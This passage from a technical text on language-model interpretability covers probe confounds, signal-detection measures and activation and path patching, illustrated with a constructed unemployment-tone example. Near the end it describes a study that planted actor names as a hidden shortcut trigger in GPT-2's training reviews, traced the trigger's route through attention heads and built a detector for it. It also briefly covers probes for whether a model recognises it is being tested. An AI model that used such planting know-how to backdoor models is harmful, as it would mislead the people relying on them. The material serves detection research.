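To detect a substitution, the investigator needs one probe for the trend and another for the tone. Both should be trained on equal numbers of passages for each of the four combinations of trend and tone, so that tone doesn't predict the trend. If most of the training passages about falling unemployment were cheerful, the trend probe would learn to use tone as well, and its accuracy might not show this. Suppose one probe scores each passage 1 if unemployment fell and 0 if it rose, and a second probe adds 0.5 to that score if the passage is cheerful. The second probe's scores are 1 or 1.5 when unemployment fell and 0 or 0.5 when it rose, so it has a perfect AUROC, just like the first, even though it also responds to tone.

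*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that this happens in practice. In one experiment, Klein trained probes on two open-weight models to detect whether a restaurant reviewer liked the service. When opinions of the food and the service agreed in 90 percent of the training reviews, probes with equivalent AUROCs differed greatly in how much they responded to the food. In Qwen2.5-7B, rewriting only the comments about food moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 percent of the average gap between reviews with good and bad service. These errors came mostly from the probes' training data. In product reviews, first-person writing is unrelated to satisfaction, but probes for satisfaction responded to it after Klein correlated the two in the training data. Training on uncorrelated data removed most of these effects.

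Klein also found that choosing the probe that did best on conflict items usually reduced sensitivity to the unwanted property, with little loss of accuracy. But the trend probe also has to work on congruent items, because a probe that read tone backwards would get every conflict item right.

Balanced training cannot separate two properties that the model itself represents in much the same way. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, trained probes to read facts such as a person's year of birth or a city's population, then tested each probe on the other facts. A probe trained on the year in which people started work predicted their year of birth better than the probe trained on birth years did. Since the two years are closely related in real life, Takagi and colleagues used a partial correlation,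 which measures how far *x* and *y* go together once their shared relation to *z* has been removed:

*r*(*x*, *y* | *z*) = (*r*xy − *r*xz *r*yz) / √((1 − *r*xz²)(1 − *r*yz²))

In Llama 3.1 8B, the work-year probe had a partial correlation below 0.2 with the work year and above 0.4 with the birth year. The birth-year probe was much less contaminated. Someone who relied on the work-year probe could conclude that the model was using the work year when it was using the birth year.

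The same study found one attribute mixing with another in the probes, and a different kind of interference in the models' answers. When a question such as "What is the area of Sapporo?" followed several examples of other places' areas, the answer drifted towards the average of the example figures. The drift grew with the number of examples and was greater in smaller models. Probe readings also followed the example figures, and were more weakly related to the answers. These results show that irrelevant numbers can influence an answer, but not that a model asked for a city's area reports something about its population.

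Once both probes work, the investigator can relate their readings to the model's answer:

Δ = *c* + *a*·(trend reading) + *b*·(tone reading)

This is the logit-difference equation from the constructed unemployment example, with probe readings in place of the known labels. Readings vary even among passages with the same labels. If the model answers from tone, it should lean further towards "no" on the gloomy passages that the tone probe scores as gloomiest. Questions about a rise need a separate regression, because the signs of the coefficients may reverse.

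The table lists what the results would mean. "Readable" means the trend probe works on conflict items, including those the model answers wrongly.

| Δ follows | Trend readable | Trend not readable |
|---|---|---|
| **Trend only** | The model answers the posed question | The probe has missed something, since the answer depends on it |
| **Tone only** | Substitution: the model worked out the trend but did not use it | Substitution: the model never worked out the trend, unless the probe missed it |
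| **Both** | The model blends the two, and the larger effect decides conflict items | The probe has missed something |
| **Neither** | A fixed preference for one answer, or some other substitute question | The model does not know, or answers some other question |

In the constructed example, the model got 78 of the 200 conflict items wrong. If the trend probe were right on 70 of those 78, most of the errors would belong in the left column. If it were right on 39 of them, it would do no better than chance.

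The regression has two weaknesses. Noise in a reading shrinks that reading's coefficient, so pairing a poor trend probe with a good tone probe will exaggerate the importance of tone. Also, a reading at the last position may reflect the answer instead of helping to produce it. Readings from earlier positions avoid the second problem, but the model may not have compared the figures by then.

### Why a readable property may go unused

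A model's final step uses very little of what its hidden states contain. The logit difference is

Δ = **u**·**h**

where **h** is the final hidden state after rescaling, and **u** is the model's list of output weights for "yes" minus its list for "no". Anything in **h** at right angles to **u** has no effect on Δ. A probe finds its own direction **w** from the labels, and **w** may point somewhere quite different from **u**. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports a case from the training of Pythia-6.9B, whose hidden states distinguished singular from plural subjects before the model's own output did.

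The right value can be readable from a model's hidden states even when the model answers incorrectly. In one test condition in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right value in 73.9 percent of the cases where the model chose the wrong one, compared with about 2 percent expected from guessing.

To show that a model uses a property, an investigator has to change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues removed the direction a probe had found and measured the effect on the model's performance. Activation patching is another such test. Without such a test, a large tone coefficient shows only that tone and answer are associated.

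### Checking what the probe has learned

A probe can also succeed by computing something the model has not computed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising which word had which tag.

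A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 on the random tags. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8. Because the network was much better at memorising random tags, its success on the real task was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*; it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Shrinking the network's hidden layer increased selectivity, but dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not reliably do so. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines, but objects that random tags make an unnatural task, on which the best possible model only memorises.

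When whole stories are held out, a simpler control is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. Its AUROC on new stories should fall to 0.5, as it did in Laubrock's study. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compared probes against yes-or-no answers about cause and effect. It used this control and also kept each question in the same set as its reversed version.

A problem specific to the unemployment question is that the probe may compute the trend itself, which neither control would detect. If a hidden state stores the earlier and later figures along separate directions, even a linear probe can subtract one from the other and get the trend right when the model never compared them. One check is to test the probe on stories that leave it no figures to subtract, such as one reporting that fewer people were out of work in June than in March. Success would suggest that the model represents the direction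 of change itself, but failure would prove little, since the model might represent the two kinds of story differently.

A classifier that sees only the text is also a useful comparison. In the unemployment stories, swapping the figures leaves the words unchanged, so a classifier that only counts words cannot recover the trend. In other tasks, the wording can reveal the answer. Villuri and colleagues asked a model whether conclusions followed from premises, and a probe told valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.962. With the premises deleted it still reached 0.817, because many of the invalid conclusions sounded implausible by themselves. When the invalid conclusions only swapped who did what, deleting the premises lowered the AUROC much more, from 0.915 to 0.592. The equivalent check here would be to delete the earlier unemployment figure. If a probe could still read the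 trend, it would be relying on something other than a comparison of the two figures.

The wording of the prompt can also affect what a probe finds. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Each probe is a direction found by subtracting the average hidden state on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël tried 36 pairs of wordings around identical tasks. Directions found with the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but the similarity between different wordings was only 0.37. Depending on the wording, larger models appeared either more or less aware of being tested. An investigator should therefore fit the trend and tone probes under several phrasings of the question.

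### A threshold in the wrong place

If the trend probe passes all these checks and the model still gets the conflict items wrong, the model may have the right evidence but too high or too low a threshold for answering "yes". In that case, it would not be answering a substitute question.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, treats these as separate matters. *Sensitivity* is how well a judge's evidence separates two kinds of case, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the judge requires before saying "yes". The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"). If the scores for each kind of case form a bell curve of the same width, d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Laubrock calculates it from the AUROC:

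d′ = √2 · *z*(AUROC)

Here *z* converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, 0.76 gives about 1, and 0.24 gives about −1. A negative d′ means the cases that should score higher tend to score lower.

Moving the threshold cannot make d′ negative, because it has the same effect as adding a constant to every score, which doesn't change the order of the passages. A badly placed threshold can still make a model answer "yes" to everything.

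Villuri and colleagues describe an extreme case of a misplaced threshold. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 conclusions, half of which followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time and so scored 50 percent. A probe read the correct verdict with an AUROC of 0.964, but the model's output also carried much of this information, since the logit difference alone had an AUROC of 0.887. The difference was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for valid and invalid conclusions alike, which is why the answer was always "yes".

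Subtracting one constant from every logit difference raised the model's accuracy to 81.0 percent. Villuri and colleagues chose the constant using other logical structures, and subtracting the median worked equally well. Putting four worked examples in the prompt similarly raised accuracy to 81.4 percent, mainly by moving the scores back around zero. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the scores got further from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). The constant did not fully carry over from one wording of the prompt to another, so it needs to be estimated again for each wording.

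A less extreme offset can look just like a substitution. In the equation Δ = *c* + *aT* + *bM*, the trend *T* and the tone *M* are each +1 or −1. Suppose *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, so the trend counts twice as much as the tone, but *c* = −2, a strong preference for "no".

| Passage | Δ | Answer to "did unemployment fall?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fell, cheerful | −2 + 2 + 1 = 1 | "Yes", correct |
| Fell, gloomy | −2 + 2 − 1 = −1 | "No", wrong |
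| Rose, cheerful | −2 − 2 + 1 = −3 | "No", correct |
| Rose, gloomy | −2 − 2 − 1 = −5 | "No", correct |

The model gets every congruent item right and half of the conflict items wrong, so the formula for *s*, the share of answers that go by tone, gives 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. But adding 2 to every logit difference would make all four answers correct. The errors are all wrong "no" answers, which suggests a bias toward "no" rather than reliance on tone. A model that went by tone would also say "yes" to cheerful passages about rising unemployment.

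The more general test compares logit differences on the conflict items. The average Δ is *c* + *a* − *b* when unemployment fell and *c* − *a* + *b* when it rose. Subtracting the second from the first cancels *c* and leaves 2(*a* − *b*). If tone outweighs the trend, this difference is negative and the AUROC will normally be below 0.5, wherever the threshold is. In the example the difference is 2, so the trend outweighs the tone.

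An AUROC below 0.5 can also occur because the model has swapped the answer labels. When Villuri and colleagues had models answer with the arbitrary letters "A" and "B" instead of words, the AUROC for Qwen3-4B fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The model had separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but had swapped the letters. This error was not a substitution, though correcting the threshold could not fix it. Researchers can guard against this mistake by using "yes" and "no" and checking that the result holds with different labels.

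### When the evidence itself points the wrong way

Laubrock asked language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and found that several models' answers ranked the texts in the wrong order. The study used six open-weight base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, and the assistants their developers had made from them by further training, known as *post-training*. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock measured how strongly each model preferred "KI" (AI) to "Mensch" (human) instead of relying on one-word answers.

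Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well, so the models' hidden states reflected fairly ordinary differences in vocabulary and style.

The models made little use of these differences in their answers. The answers' d′ was often near zero and sometimes clearly negative. After post-training, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which means that a human text got a stronger preference for "AI" than an AI text did about three times out of four. These were differences in the strength of the preference. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model preferred the same answer for more than 95 percent of the texts, so someone looking only at the answers would have seen a fixed preference.

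Post-training made the answers worse on average. With the same prompt, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change across the six model families was −0.34, with a 95 percent interval of −0.56 to −0.11. The mean change was −0.29 when two more versions of the prompt were included. Individual results depended a good deal on the prompt's wording, and d′ fell with all three prompts in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

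Laubrock also tested whether threshold and sensitivity were separate in these models by telling them that either 20 or 80 percent of the texts were written by AI. In the 14 comparisons where neither prompt made the model give nearly the same answer to everything, the threshold moved reliably every time, and d′ changed reliably in three. A misplaced threshold therefore explains many of the constant answers, but not the reversed order behind some of them.

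On the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and hard-to-read prose as signs of AI writing. The reverse was true in these messages, because the AI had been told to write like someone in a private group chat. The models may have been answering something close to "does this sound formal?", but many features of style occur together and the analysis was only correlational.

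Negated statements gave the opposite result. Models judged whether sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false perfectly in all six base models, but the answers from two of them, OLMo 2 (d′ = 0.80) and Apertus (d′ = −0.88), did not reflect this separation. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model imitates example conversations, raised d′ to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54, the highest value the test could show, for Apertus. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 made no errors even before fine-tuning.

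Laubrock applied probes trained on simple statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India") to negated ones. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, the probes ranked false negated statements above true ones, as they would if they ignored the word "not" and detected only whether the city and country belonged together. That is a plausible substitute question here too, but Laubrock did not check whether the models' answers matched the probes' outputs on individual statements.

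Laubrock exchanged hidden states between base and fine-tuned models. For both authorship and negation, the difference between the models had reached the positions after the text by the middle of the network. Results varied in earlier layers. For example, most of OLMo 2's improvement on negation first appeared in its representation of the statement itself. Post-training can therefore change what a model represents as well as how it uses those representations.

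A training experiment comes closest to demonstrating a substitution. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news article. The labels were correct in one condition and random in another. The table gives d′ for the resulting models' answers.

| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Random labels |
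|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the models' answers on three kinds of text but made them worse than chance on chats. The fine-tuned models' hidden states still contained information that distinguished human from AI messages in chats, but their answers relied on something else. A probe trained on chats separated the two kinds of message with a d′ of 1.32 in the fine-tuned models, compared with 1.42 in the base model.

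Laubrock suspected that the models were judging chats by what distinguishes AI from human *news*. To test this, Laubrock trained a probe on news in the original base model and applied it to the chats, where it ranked the messages in the wrong order. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the models' answers was 0.68 for models trained on correct labels and 0.04 for models trained on random labels. For the models trained on correct labels, the correlation was similar among human messages alone (0.70) and AI messages alone (0.63), so it did not depend on the difference between the two groups.

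A classifier that counted words and word pairs in the news articles predicted the answers less well, at 0.32. The news probe still had a partial correlation of 0.63 with the classifier's score held constant, while the classifier's fell to 0.06 with the probe's score held constant. This comes close to the two-probe design because it compares the answers, item by item, with a specific alternative reading of the question. The question was whether an AI wrote the message, but the answers behaved more like answers to "does this resemble AI-written news?"

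Laubrock already knew that the chat answers were reversed when planning this test, and the test involved only one base model. The German test texts are private, so other researchers can repeat the main analyses of negated statements but not the authorship results on the same material. A correlation of 0.68, however specific, does not show that changing what the news probe reads would change the answer.

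## Testing which quantity drives the answer

Rewriting a gloomy passage as a cheerful one can show whether a model's answer depends on tone. Changing the model's hidden states can also show where in the model tone takes effect, and whether a trend that a probe can read affects the answer.

### Copying a state from one run into another

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. The investigator runs the model on one prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the other and replaces the hidden state at one chosen layer and position with the saved one. The later layers work from the replaced state, and the investigator records how much the logit difference changes. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend starting with whole hidden states and moving on to smaller parts, such as single attention heads.

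In a constructed example, two passages both report that unemployment fell from 6.1 to 5.8 percent, but one is cheerful and the other gloomy. Asked whether unemployment fell, the model gets the cheerful passage right, with a logit difference Δ of +2.0, and the gloomy one wrong, with a Δ of −1.0. Researchers call the run with the right answer *clean* and the other one *corrupted*. When the investigator copies one hidden state from the clean run into the corrupted run, Δ rises to +1.4. The usual summary is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

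recovery = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

= (1.4 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.8

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it had the same effect as changing the whole passage. Here the copied state accounts for 80 percent of the effect of tone.

Copying some states guarantees high recovery. Copying the state at the last position after the last layer copies the answer, and copying every state before the first layer is the same as swapping the passages. The results between these two extremes are the informative ones. If recovery is high at the positions of the gloomy details in early layers, but only at the last position in later layers, information about the tone has probably moved from the passage to the position where the model forms its answer.

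Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer, as does *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can mislead when a patch merely damages the model and leaves it with no preference between "yes" and "no". In the example, Δ would then rise from −1.0 to 0, a recovery of 0.33, although the patch carried no useful information. Investigators should therefore check that "yes" has become more likely, not only that "no" has become less likely.

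The direction of copying matters too. Copying a state from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether that state is *sufficient* to restore the right answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is *necessary*. Suppose two heads carry the tone and either one is enough. Restoring one restores the answer, but corrupting one doesn't change the answer because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring one doesn't restore the answer, but corrupting one does change it.

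Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two directions measure different things. The results differ by an interaction, the extent to which a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. This interaction tends to be small when the two prompts produce similar states. On a grammar task whose prompts differed in a single word, the two directions ranked attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On a task whose prompts differed more, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. This is another reason to match the versions of a story closely.

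### Swapping tone and trend separately

A model that uses both tone and trend would also show a high recovery for tone. To establish a substitution, the investigator therefore also needs a test that swaps only the trend and finds that the answer stays much the same.

This crossed test works best at a place where the two probes described earlier can read both quantities. It needs one passage to receive hidden states and two to donate them. If the receiving passage is gloomy and reports falling unemployment, one donor should be a cheerful version with the same figures, and the other a gloomy version with the figures reversed. Each donor differs from the receiving passage in only one respect, so copying its whole hidden state changes only that quantity and whatever the model has derived from it.

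In the example, Δ for the receiving passage is −1.0, and copying in the state from the cheerful donor raises it to +1.4. Suppose the donor with reversed figures has a Δ of −1.2 in its own run, and copying its state moves the receiving run's Δ to −1.1. The tone swap then changes Δ by 2.4 and the trend swap by only 0.1.

These raw changes are a better guide than recovery. Recovery for the trend swap would be −0.1 / −0.2 = 0.5, which looks substantial even though both changes are tiny. If a model ignores the trend, reversing the figures hardly changes its answer, so the denominator is always close to zero.

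| | Trend swap changes Δ | Trend swap barely changes Δ |
|---|---|---|
| **Tone swap changes Δ** | The model combines the two | Substitution, provided the trend swap could have worked |
| **Tone swap barely changes Δ** | The model uses the trend | No conclusion: the answer may be fixed, or depend on something else or on another part of the model |

Part of the evidence for substitution is that swapping the trend does not change the answer, so the investigator has to rule out a failed swap. One check is to read the trend probe again a few layers later. If its reading has changed from "fell" to "rose" but the answer has not changed, the model represents the new trend but does not use it. If the reading has not changed either, the swap failed. A second check is to make the same swap in passages with a neutral tone. If the model uses the trend there, the swap should change its answer.

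If no probe can find the trend anywhere in the model, the donor's states may not contain it either. The crossed test can still show that the answer does not depend on the figures, but it cannot show that the model had compared them.

Swapping each quantity alone also leaves open whether the effect of one depends on the other. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time generally cannot detect such a dependence, and recommend changing two places together. For tone and trend, this means adding a run in which both change, and calculating:

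interaction = Δ(both) − Δ(tone only) − Δ(trend only) + Δ(neither)

If Δ is +1.3 with both swaps, the interaction is 1.3 − 1.4 + 1.1 − 1.0 = 0, so tone has the same effect on Δ whether unemployment rose or fell. If Δ is −0.6 instead, the interaction is −1.9. Tone then changes Δ by 2.4 when unemployment fell but only 0.5 when it rose, so "the model goes by tone" would be too simple a description.

Kadu and colleagues ran a version of this test on two connected attention heads that help GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62 percent of its typical size, so the effect carried over well. They describe the result as exploratory.

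### What else a copied state may carry

The cheerful donor's run ends in "yes", so its hidden state may encode the upcoming "yes" as well as the tone. Copying that state could therefore change the answer even if the tone had no effect.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how easily a copied state can be misinterpreted. Quirke tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five types of question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. In each model, for each question type, Quirke looked for attention heads whose removal hurt performance on that type more than on the others.

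Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's handling of clock times looked especially promising. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other types of question. A probe could read information about the task from the selected heads. After removing the leading head, Quirke restored its original output only at the prompt's positions, which repaired 82 percent of the damage. These results suggest but do not establish that this head signals whether to add or subtract.

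Quirke then copied the head's output from a question that required adding hours into one that required subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209, but copying the output from another subtraction question raised it by 1.338. The head's output evidently carried something general about the source prompt rather than the operation.

Quirke ran the full set of controls in roughly 8 of the 15 combinations. None of the heads tested there transferred an operation cleanly, though such a head could still exist. To check the method, Quirke added a vector known to represent a task to Qwen's hidden states. This raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The method may therefore be unable to override an explicit instruction even when the copied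 state contains the right information.

The crossed test needs two similar controls. The first uses a donor from a different story with the same tone and trend as the receiving passage. This donor should change Δ very little. The second uses a donor whose answer is "yes" for an unrelated reason, such as a gloomy passage with the question "Does the café owner appear?" If either donor changes Δ about as much as the cheerful one, the effect of the tone swap is not specific to tone.

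The investigator can also copy the cheerful state into a run that asks whether unemployment *rose*. This would push the answer towards "yes" if the state carries a "yes", but towards "no" if it carries a cheerful tone that the model treats as a sign of falling unemployment. The test doesn't work on a model that literally answers "does this sound cheerful?", because both would then push towards "yes". The unrelated "yes" donor is a better control for that case.

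### Swapping part of a state

Sometimes no donor differs in only one quantity, as when an investigator has to work with real news stories. The alternative is to swap only part of the hidden state. If **w** is a direction of length 1 that represents tone, the patched state is

**h**′ = **h** + [(**h**donor − **h**) · **w**] **w**

This gives **h** the donor's value along **w** and leaves everything at right angles to **w** unchanged.

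*RAVEL* (2024) scores such swaps on whether they change the intended property and leave the others alone. *MIB* (2025) applied both criteria to Gemma-2 2B's knowledge of cities. Swapping a whole hidden state between cities was only around 50 percent accurate, or less, at changing the country while preserving the continent and language. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find the part of a state whose swap produces the expected answers, did much better in the middle layers.

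But a method trained to produce the expected answer may do so through a mechanism the model never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention create hidden states unlike those the model produces by itself. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how much this matters by adding artificial pathways to four models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an unusual hidden state could activate them.

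On a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successful swaps got more than half of their effect from the artificial pathways when these were of the three more visible kinds. A standard measure of how far the patched states were from normal ones failed to detect these swaps. Its AUROC was 0.21 to 0.46, so swaps that worked through the artificial pathways tended to look more normal than genuine ones.

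Whole-state swaps fared better. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found none whose success depended on individual neurons going outside their usual range. Their test would miss most cases where every neuron stayed within its range but the combination was unusual. The result still favours whole-state swaps between closely matched prompts, with partial swaps as a fallback.

Partial swaps also become ambiguous when a model represents the two quantities similarly. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) studied how models confuse whether a conclusion follows from its premises with whether it is believable. Adding a direction for plausibility to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B changed their judgments of validity, and adding a direction for validity changed their judgments of plausibility. The two directions were very similar, and greater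 similarity was associated with stronger confusion between the questions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, moving a state one unit along the first also moves it 0.8 units along the second. Adding the plausibility direction therefore also moves the state along the validity direction, so the changed judgments do not show that the models replaced one question with the other.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report a signal that a probe could read but that was of little use for changing answers. On mathematics problems, the probe predicted from Qwen2.5-3B's hidden states whether its reasoning would reach a wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.95. In a separate test, it reached 0.79 after only the first reasoning step, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only the text.

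Yuan and colleagues tried to use this signal to correct the errors in four ways:

- Pushing hidden states away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest push lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 6.
- Generating twelve attempts and choosing the one the probe liked best gave 62 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for taking the most common answer. At least one attempt was right on 88 percent of the problems.
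- Asking the model to try again whenever the probe predicted an error did not improve accuracy.
- Mixing hidden states from a correct attempt into a new one, in equal parts, cut accuracy from 65 percent to zero.

They conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. The probe is clearly useful as a warning, but the patching result is weak evidence about causation. Patching mixed two lines of reasoning half and half, which probably created a state the model would never produce on its own, so the collapse shows only that the patch disrupted the model. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33 to 47 percent, which fits poorly with the claim that the signal has no causal role.

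An error signal can indicate that an answer will be wrong without indicating the right one, so changing it might not improve the answer even if the model uses it. Swapping in the trend from a donor passage with reversed figures can supply a specific alternative, that unemployment rose. Finding no effect is therefore more informative for the trend swap than for the error signal, provided that the swap delivered the new trend.

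### Tracing the route from cue to answer

Tone could influence the answer directly, or the gloomy details could first make the model wrongly represent unemployment as rising and then answer from that representation. Ordinary patching cannot separate these possibilities, because the patched state affects everything computed after it.

*Path patching* restricts the change to one route by altering what a particular later component receives from the patched one, while the other components receive what they did in the original run. If tone changes the answer only through the components that represent the trend, the model is misjudging the trend because of the tone. If the effect bypasses those components, the model is substituting tone for the trend in the readout.

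Testing every route this way is slow. As *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes, a complete account of *n* components would require 2ⁿ runs, which is already 1,024 for ten components. *Attribution patching* estimates the effect of each patch instead:

estimated effect = (saved state − current state) · gradient of Δ

The gradient measures how quickly Δ changes as each number in the state changes. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so the investigator doesn't need a separate run for each patch. The method can score whole components, such as attention heads (*nodes*), or the connections between them (*edges*). Edge scores can show that a head matters because of what it sends to one particular later head.

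The estimate assumes that Δ changes at a constant rate between the two states, and it can be badly wrong when the rate varies. A common improvement, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. It is still an approximation, so investigators should confirm the most important components with real patches.

### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a shortcut in a model and then traced it. They trained GPT-2 to classify two-sentence extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name into 0.3 percent of the training reviews, using one actor for positive reviews and another for negative ones. (The figure appears as 0.03 percent in one place in the paper, but 72 of the 24,862 training reviews is 0.3 percent.) They chose the actors arbitrarily. One pair was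 Morgan Freeman for positive reviews and Adam Sandler for negative ones.

They then put each name into about 10,000 new reviews. The table shows the percentage of these reviews that the models classified correctly, averaged over four training runs with different actors.

| True sentiment | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
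| **Negative** | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1 to 54.3 percent when the reviews contained the name planted in negative training reviews. Accuracy fell by an average of 33 points across both kinds of conflict item. It fell by 11 points when the names appeared in 0.1 percent of the training reviews, and when they appeared in 1 percent, the models misclassified almost every conflict item. The names still lowered accuracy when a fifth of the training reviews containing them had the opposite label.

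At 0.3 percent, the models combined the name with the content of the review. When the name from negative reviews was inserted, they classified 54.3 percent of positive reviews and 12.6 percent of negative reviews as positive. These figures would have been equal if the models had relied on the name alone, as they nearly did at 1 percent. Relying on a single name is a shortcut and hardly a substitute question, but the study is valuable because the researchers knew exactly which cue to look for.

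To trace how the name affects the answer, Eshuijs and colleagues took 200 positive reviews containing the name associated with negative reviews. They replaced the name with a random one of the same gender and number of tokens, saved the model's internal activity, and used path patching to copy that activity into runs with the planted name. A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effects on the answer, and head 11.2 (head 2 in layer 11) had the largest of all. This head attended more to the planted name than to random names, and pushed the answer further toward the sentiment associated with that name.

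Eshuijs and colleagues then used path patching again to find the components that fed these heads. The most important was the first layer's *MLP*, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. It seems that the early layers add information to the name's position, and the late heads then carry it to the position where the answer forms. The researchers call this a premature decision, made before the model has processed the whole review. It may be more accurate to say that the model gives one name too much weight, because the late heads act at the end of the prompt, where the whole review is available.

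To test whether they had found the whole route, they kept a random name in the text and copied in only the activity along this route from a run with the planted name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1 to 72.1 percent, compared with 63.5 percent when the text contained the planted name. By their calculation, the route reproduced 57 percent of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69 percent on negative reviews, where the name raises accuracy. The rest of the effect must have travelled by other routes.

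Switching off the late heads cut the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point, so the heads contributed little to ordinary classification. With the heads off, the name from negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points, but the name from positive reviews still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3 points.

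Such tests can underestimate a head's importance because other heads may take over its function. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda put that compensation at about 70 percent of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour in many late heads across models of different sizes and families, though the compensation was imperfect.

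Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example of how poorly such effects add up. On the sentence-completion task about John and Mary, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for the task lowered it by about 4.7. So a small change after removing a head is poor evidence that the model doesn't use it. Compensation is less of a worry for the film-review result, because switching off the heads had a large effect there.

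The particular heads also varied between training runs. Late attention heads and early MLPs mattered in every run, but head 11.2 was not always the most important. When the planted names were rarer, more components were involved, and the most important head no longer responded differently to planted and random names. Someone looking for the same shortcut in another model would have to find the heads again.

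Eshuijs and colleagues turned their findings into a detector called *Head-based Token Attribution*. It selects the heads whose output most strongly favours one label, then scores each token in the review:

score of token *i* = sum over selected heads of (attention paid to *i*) × (logit difference the head would produce from *i*)

A token scores highly if a head attends to it and the information the head extracts from it favours one label. The detector was tested on 1,000 positive reviews, each containing either the planted name or a random one, and compared with two established methods. LIME removes words at random and measures how the output changes, while Integrated Gradients uses the averaged gradients described above.

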